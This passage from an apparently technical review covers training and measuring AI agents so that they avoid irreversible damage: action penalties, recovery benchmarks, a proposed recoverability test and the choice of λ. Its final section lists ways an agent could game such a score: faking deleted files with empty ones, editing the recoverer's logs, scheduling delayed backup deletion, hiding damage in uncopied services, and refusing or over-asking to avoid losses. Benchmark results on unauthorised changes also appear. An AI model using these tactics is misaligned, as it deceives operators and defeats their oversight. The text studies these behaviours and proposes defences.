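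These results do not rule out learning from mistakes, because all the models were small and most of the bad steps were inefficient or incorrect calls. Only three of the 18 classes broke the safety rules. The experiment is better evidence that developers need to include training examples of every careful step they want, especially asking which of two things the user means.

### Penalising the step and rewarding the result

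EffectWorld's agents imitated recorded runs. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) instead used reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for forbidden steps.

A common way to train language models is to have the model attempt the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the spread of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

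Suppose an agent tries four times to free space on the disk from the earlier example. All four attempts succeed, but the last also wipes the backup. The table uses a penalty of λ = 1 and leaves out the scaling.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage from the outcome | Penalty | Advantage from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives the data | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Archives the data | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
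| Deletes the data, keeps the backup | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wipes the data and backup | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |

The outcome reward doesn't distinguish between these four attempts, so only the penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer one over another. This would still be true if all four had failed.

In Li and Shi's method, a fixed set of rules checks each action as the agent takes it. When an action violates a rule, training applies a penalty λ to the text of that action rather than to the whole run. Completing a required step, such as reading a file before changing it, adds a credit β. The method scales the penalties and credits separately from the outcome reward before combining them, so that neither outweighs the other.

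On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes broke the rules in nearly every run. With the full method, almost every run was free of violations and task success stayed high. Li and Shi then tested Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks where the agent can delete real files inside a container. The figures are averages over five training runs.

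| | Outcome reward only | With penalties for harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per run | About 4 | About 13 |

Violations fell to less than a fifth, and this was not because the agent gave up. The difference in task success was within the noise, but the agent could hardly do the tasks in the first place, so the result cannot show whether a capable model would get less useful work done. Li and Shi acknowledge this and call testing a highly capable model an important next step.

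### When a penalty stops the agent from working

A penalty alone can stop an agent from doing its task. Li and Shi trained a larger model to prove theorems with a penalty for invalid steps and no reward for finishing. In all three training runs, its success rate fell to about zero, because the easiest way to avoid an invalid step is to attempt nothing. They call this the inaction trap. An impact penalty causes the same problem when λ is too high.

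They recommend four precautions:

- Penalise specific actions, never a lack of progress.
- Keep the reward for completing the task.
- Give credit for the safe alternative as well as a penalty for the harmful one.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes tries the safe alternative, and that it cannot earn the credit by cheating.

The last precaution is especially important for backups. In one test, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file, or the write would silently fail. The agents never tried reading the access file, so a reward for reading it could have no effect, and every method based on reward alone ended with no successes. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded every time. Likewise, if an agent never tries copying a folder before deleting it, a reward for making copies will have no effect until someone shows it how.

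Rules also have to fit the task. On a benchmark of airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before a risky tool call made the agent stop making such calls. Rules taken from the airline's policy prevented this, but the agent still did no better than with the outcome reward alone. The remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, which no simple rule can determine.

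Li and Shi also tried letting the model judge its own actions. On one set of tasks, the model caught every violation but raised false alarms about 6% of the time. Training with a penalty based on its judgments left 0.94 violations per run, compared with 0.38 for the fixed rules. Any recoverability score based on a language model's judgment could have the same weakness. Such judgments may be useful for deciding when to ask a person, but testing restoration on a copy of the system is a safer basis for reward.

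### Avoiding listed acts or preserving recoverability

All this training discourages particular acts: overwriting a user's edit, deleting without asking, or running a forbidden command. Preserving recoverability is a different objective, and the same action can be acceptable under one but not the other.

| What the agent does | Judged by a list of destructive acts | Judged by lost recoverability |
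|---|---|---|
| Overwrites an edit in a document with a full version history | Violation | Small loss |
| Copies a folder to the owner's archive, then deletes the original without asking | Violation | Small loss |
| Deletes the only copy of a file after the user agrees | Allowed | Total loss of that file |
| Cuts the backup window from 30 days to one | Usually not on the list | Large loss, which may go unnoticed for weeks |

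The third row is compatible with the list. Users are entitled to delete their own files, and the exemption for requested erasure would cover this deletion if the user knew that no other copy existed. But an agent trained only to ask has no reason to check for other copies and tell the user there are none. The last row is more worrying. EffectWorld's checker would let an agent shorten the backup window without asking if someone had declared the tool a "write", since the setting is easy to change back, even though the backups that expired as a result would be hard to recover.

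A list still has advantages. A program can check actions against it instantly, and an agent can learn it from a modest number of examples. It also covers harms that have little to do with restoring data, such as purchases the user did not want.

Li and Shi's method could bring training closer to the broader target, because its rules can refer to the state of the system as well as the command. A developer could penalise the agent for deleting data when no other copy exists, and reward it for making a copy first. The training program would need to check the copy by restoring it with the owner's credentials. Otherwise the agent could earn the reward with an empty archive, or with one that only the agent can open.

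Such a habit may not carry over to new tools. An agent that has learned to copy folders before deleting them may still drop a database table without saving a copy, just as EffectWorld's agents asked before sending email but paid for goods without asking. Developers therefore need to test the habit on tools that were absent from training.

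## Putting a recoverability score into practice: cost, measurement and weight

To test whether an agent's careful habits carry over to unfamiliar tools, developers need a measure that doesn't depend on a list of destructive acts. Each of the four approaches provides part of such a measure, with different drawbacks.

| Approach | What it needs | What it costs to run | What it detects | What it misses | Where it fits best |
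|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility in safe reinforcement learning | A starting state or labelled dangers, and a planner or many practice runs | Much training, then one quick estimate per action | Losing the way back | How much more the agent destroys after the first irreversible step | Training in a simulator |
| Relative reachability | A baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the agent, and a list of states or recovery goals | Grows with the square of the number of states, unless a short list replaces them | How many states an action puts out of reach, and by how much | Anything missing from the list, and costs other than steps | Evaluation on a copy, or training in small worlds |
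| Attainable utility preservation | A no-op and auxiliary rewards | One value estimate per auxiliary reward | Changes in the ability to pursue other goals | Anything on which no auxiliary reward depends, and delayed harm unless it simulates the future | Training, or evaluation with real follow-up tasks |
| Operational practice | Snapshots, separate credentials and compensating actions | Storage, upkeep and restoration tests | Nothing by itself, but it can repair damage from any cause | Messages people have read, physical effects and damage found too late | Deployment |

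Backups are the only protection here that an operator can install without training anything, but they don't influence what the agent chooses. Penalties do, but they need a simulator or reliable value estimates, which few companies have for their own systems. Evaluation avoids much of this difficulty because a tester can wait until a run is over and try recovery on a copy of the system, whereas a penalty requires predicting in advance whether recovery will be possible.

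### What a copy costs

Copying an agent's environment has become fast. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves only what has changed since the last copy. On coding tasks, it took about 11 milliseconds to save an agent's files and running programs and about 2 milliseconds to restore them. E2B, an existing sandbox system, took about 1.1 seconds and 0.4 seconds on the same tasks. Even E2B's times are negligible for a test that makes only a few copies per run.

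A copy of the sandbox leaves out any outside service the agent has changed. If the agent edits a remote database and writes a local report about it, restoring the sandbox removes the report but not the edits. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) passes calls to outside services through a program that records a compensating action for each change. A rollback restores the local copy and then runs those actions. The method added 1% to 3% to completion time on system and database administration tasks.

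Someone has to write such a program for each service. For a test, it is simpler to replace the outside services with imitations that the tester can copy along with everything else.

### A proposed measurement

The following procedure is a proposal, not an established test, although researchers have already used most of its steps separately.

1. The tester lists recovery goals and names who must be able to achieve each one. For example, an administrator must be able to restore this morning's customer table.
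2. Just before the agent starts, the tester copies the environment. One copy runs on without the agent, with the same scripted colleagues and customers, and serves as the baseline.
3. The agent does its task in the other copy. The tester saves the result and switches the agent off.
4. The scripted colleagues carry on working in the saved result, so that there is later work to lose.
5. A recoverer, which can be a team of people or another agent, gets a fixed budget of time and money. It has only the access that the people named in the goals would have, and it tries to restore everything the task did not require the agent to change.
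6. The tester records the share of goals restored, the time, the cost and the share of later work lost.
7. Other agents attempt the same follow-up tasks from the baseline and from the saved result without repairs, and the tester compares their success rates.

The last step estimates attainable utility for whoever uses the system next, applying the future-tasks argument from Krakovna et al. (2020).

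The following example results for the disk case are invented. They assume 20 recovery goals, 20 follow-up tasks, and a recoverer who costs $40 an hour and has four hours to work.

| | No agent | Agent archives | Agent deletes, keeps backup | Agent wipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frees the disk space | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery goals restored | 20 | 20 | 19 | 3 |
| Recovery time | None | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours (the limit) |
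| Recovery cost | $0 | $7 | $80 | $160 |
| Later work lost | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Follow-up tasks completed | 18 | 18 | 15 | 6 |

The agent that wiped the disk caused no loss of later work, because the recoverer had no backup to restore over that work. The tester therefore has to read that row together with the share of goals restored.

A fall from 18 completed follow-up tasks to 15 is hard to judge without knowing how bad the result could have been. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures catastrophe on a scale with two reference points. One is the value people would have had if nobody had deployed the agent. The other is the value of a world that bears no relation to what people want, as if their past work had never improved it. For software, a newly installed, empty computer is roughly equivalent to the second. If follow-up agents complete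 2 of the 20 tasks on an empty computer, then deletion destroyed (18 − 15) / (18 − 2), or about 19%, of the value at stake, and wiping destroyed 75%.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), undisturbed runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A tester who compared the agent's result with a second run would mistake ordinary variation for damage. Comparing the result with the baseline copy removes part of this problem, but the recoverer and the follow-up agents also vary, so the tester should run them several times, including on the baseline. If the recoverer reaches only 95% of the goals on a system the agent never touched, 95% is the highest score any agent can be expected to get.

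Repeated recovery attempts are feasible. During training in *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) saved the machine state left by a failed agent and started 16 recovery attempts from it. With 16 attempts, the standard error of the success rate can be as high as 12.5 percentage points, so telling two similar agents apart takes many more attempts or many different tasks.

The recoverer's model, instructions and budget should stay the same for every agent under test. A sensible way to set the budget is to limit both model calls and rollbacks, as Yu and colleagues did. The instructions should state plainly that the job is to restore the system. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) concludes that agents operating a computer have some recovery ability that ordinary tasks do not bring out.

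A recoverability score also depends on what the recoverer knows. *ContinuityBench*, a framework for interrupting agents and resuming their half-finished tasks, varies how much the resuming agent learns about the earlier work. A recoverability test should give the recoverer the information the owner would have in practice, such as the operator's log, but not the first agent's private notes.

The tester can also check how delay affects recovery by starting one attempt immediately and another after moving the copy's clock forward by 30 days, so that expired backups disappear.

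A clumsy recoverer could also make the first agent look worse than it was. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), the experimenters split a run into two branches from the same state, attempted recovery in only one, and counted both the failures that recovery fixed and the successes it turned into failures. A tester can likewise check for damage by rerunning the follow-up tasks after the recovery. If a task that succeeded before the repairs repeatedly fails after them, the recoverer probably caused the failure.

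### Existing tests rate the recoverer

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a benchmark of 50 computer-use tasks on a simulated Linux desktop that begin after something has gone wrong. The harms include lost data, exposed personal information, malicious programs and financial damage. Each starting situation appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50. People watch two complete recoveries from the same situation and choose the better one.

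Li and colleagues compared plain Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two versions that wrote several recovery plans and picked one before acting. In the first version, a language model picked the plan using a list of qualities that people value. In the second, a small model trained on 1,150 human comparisons picked it. On a scale like the one used for chess ratings, the first version scored 75 points above the plain model and the second scored 120 points above it, which means the second would win about two-thirds of comparisons with the plain model.

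Human preference is a weak measure of how much a recovery restores. Two people who independently compared the same pairs of written plans agreed at a level of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters favoured quick, narrowly targeted plans, and thoroughness counted against a plan. In one task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. The recovering agent deletes the message and posts the file in the right channel. This looks like a good recovery, but it cannot help if someone has already read the data.

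To build Recovery-Bench, Letta had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the runs that failed (*Introducing Recovery-Bench*, 2025). Five stronger models then tried to finish the tasks from where those runs had ended. They averaged 11.2%, compared with 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start. Part of the gap may come from selection, since tasks that one model has failed are probably harder than average.

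The models also ranked differently in recovery than from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start, at 34.8%, but came third in recovery, behind GPT-5, which came first despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start. These models are now old, but the change in ranking is good evidence that recovery is a separate skill. Letta also found that models did best when given only the damaged environment, worse with a summary of the failed run, and worst with its full history.

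BackBench and Recovery-Bench both hold the damage fixed and vary the recoverer, so they measure skill at recovering. To measure recoverability, a benchmark could instead have the same recoverer work on what ten different agents left behind. Differences in its success would then reflect how recoverable each agent left the system.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) comes closest to this reversed design, although the paper is about locating failures. Its recoverer is a script that replays the benchmark's correct actions after each step of a failed run and checks whether they still produce the right database. If the actions stop working after some step, that step put the goal out of reach. The table gives the results for customer-service agents handling airline requests.

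| Agent | Failed runs | Share in which the goal went out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39 | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 14.8% |
| Mistral-24B | 30 | 0% |

An agent can get a low share by giving up early, since it then leaves everything intact. That does not seem to explain Mistral's result, because Mistral completed 20 of its 50 runs and Llama-3.1-8B completed 16. But a different model played Mistral's customers, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

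The kind of task mattered about as much as the agent. In a larger set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B made the goal unreachable in 36.4% of its airline failures but only 2.3% of its retail failures. Testers should therefore compare agents only on the same tasks.

The share of failures counted as unrecoverable also depends on how recovery is defined. For a coding agent, Naagarajan and Streif counted 7.6% of failures as unrecoverable if that meant the code still failed its tests after the reference repair, but 52.4% if it meant the repair could no longer be applied as written.

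Their script has two limits as a recoverability test. It can only follow preset steps, so it would count a mistaken booking as unrecoverable even if a person could easily cancel it. It also examined only failed runs, so it would miss the agent that wipes the disk but passes its task.

### Choosing λ

A tester can report several figures, but training with a penalty requires a value for λ. The relative-reachability penalties for the disk example were 0.07 for archiving, 0.129 for deleting and 0.70 for wiping. The agent is indifferent between two actions when

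λ = difference in task reward / difference in penalty

Wiping earns 0.1 more than deleting, but its penalty is 0.571 higher, so the agent switches from wiping to deleting when the penalty's weight reaches 0.1 / 0.571 ≈ 0.175. By the same calculation, it switches from deleting to archiving at 0.3 / 0.0587 ≈ 5.1, and from archiving to doing nothing at 0.6 / 0.07 ≈ 8.6.

| Range of λ | What the agent does | Example λ | Archive | Delete | Wipe |
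|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.175 | Wipes | 0.1 | 0.593 | 0.887 | 0.930 |
| 0.175 to 5.1 | Deletes, keeps the backup | 1 | 0.530 | 0.771 | 0.300 |
| 5.1 to 8.6 | Archives | 6 | 0.180 | 0.128 | −3.200 |
| Above 8.6 | Nothing | 10 | −0.100 | −0.387 | −6.000 |

The last three columns give each action's task reward minus its penalty at the example λ. Doing nothing is always worth 0.

Few owners could name a suitable λ, but most could say which of two outcomes they prefer. If an owner prefers archiving to deleting, λ must be above 5.1. If the same owner also prefers archiving to leaving the disk full, λ must be below 8.6. The designer can pick a value in between, such as 6.6, and check it against choices that weren't used to set it.

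Sometimes no λ fits the owner's preferences. For example, if the penalty is undiscounted, no λ makes the agent archive, so the designer has to change how the penalty measures loss.

A value of λ that works on one system may fail on another. Relative reachability averages over all states, so adding four states that no action makes harder to reach would halve every penalty in the disk example and double every threshold for λ. An agent with λ = 6.6 would then delete instead of archiving, even though the data had not changed. Summing the losses instead of averaging them avoids this.

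Adjusting λ during use, as Overman and Bayati do, also avoids having to guess it, but the system has to observe losses first.

### Two scores instead of one sum

Evaluations should report task success and lost recoverability separately. Suppose one agent completes 90% of its tasks and destroys 30% of the recovery goals, while another completes 65% and destroys 5%. With λ = 1, both have a combined score of 0.60, though few operators would consider them interchangeable. Separate scores also let readers who disagree with the choice of λ recalculate the combined score using their own value, which they couldn't do from the combined score alone.

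*Task Success Is Not Enough* shows how much a second score can reveal. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks and counts each agent's unauthorised changes. The table gives results for four of the eleven models.

| Model | Goals met | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |

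GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 look the same on task success, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in three times as many runs. Across all the models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal included such a change. Ambiguous requests inflate that figure because the benchmark counts their goal as met whatever the agent does. On clear requests, the figure was 4.1%. The benchmark measures whether a change was authorised, so it counts an unwanted comment that anyone can delete the same as an email that nobody can recall, whereas a recoverability score would distinguish between them.

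An agent that loses 1% of the recovery goals in every run has the same average recoverability score as one that loses all of them in one run out of a hundred. Testers should therefore report both the average and how often the agent put an essential goal completely out of reach.

Operators can use recoverability scores to decide which of an agent's calls a person reviews. In a simulation, *CASEL* (2026) found that choosing actions for review by their likely consequences and reversibility roughly halved severe side effects, compared with choosing the actions the agent was least certain about. Adding a budget for the whole run did not help. The finding is consistent with the case of an agent that wipes a disk with complete confidence, which a review based on uncertainty would miss.

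### How an agent could game the score

Any score used in training gives the agent a reason to find cheap ways of raising it.

An agent could make needless copies by duplicating every file before every step. This would use up disk space it was supposed to free and leave personal data in places that nobody checks when a customer asks for erasure. The tester should add storage and clean-up to the recovery cost, and treat copies that restore nothing new as side effects. A copy should count only if the owner can open it with their own credentials.

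**Refusing useful work.** An agent can avoid most losses by doing nothing or by asking about everything. Measuring task success detects the first habit. To detect the second, *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts how often an agent given a clear request changed nothing, failed the task and ended with a question. The rate ranged from 2.6% to 17.3% across agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate and also made the fewest unauthorised changes.

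In the experiments, telling the agent to confirm risky changes cut the share of runs with unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points. Asking the agent to list its intended changes before making them lowered the share of goals met by only 2 to 7 points, but clearly reduced unauthorised changes in just one model.

An agent could hide a loss by replacing a deleted file with an empty one of the same name, or by editing the log the recoverer relies on. The tester should compare files' contents as well as their names, and should make the copies and keep the logs from outside the agent's environment. Xie and colleagues paused and copied the whole virtual machine before running the task's own tests, so the tests could not alter the saved state either.

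**Postponing losses.** A script that deletes the backup an hour after the run would leave the saved result looking perfect. If the copy runs for a while with its clock moved forward before recovery begins, the score will include this delayed damage. This also catches an agent that has shortened the backup window without deleting anything itself.

An agent could move losses out of view by doing damage in a service that the tester didn't copy. The tester should log every outgoing call and count its effect as unrecovered unless someone has tested a way to undo it.

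If the recovery goals never change, training may teach the agent to protect the 20 listed items and neglect everything else. The tester should keep some goals secret and replace them regularly. Data owners should help write them, since they know which files they would miss.
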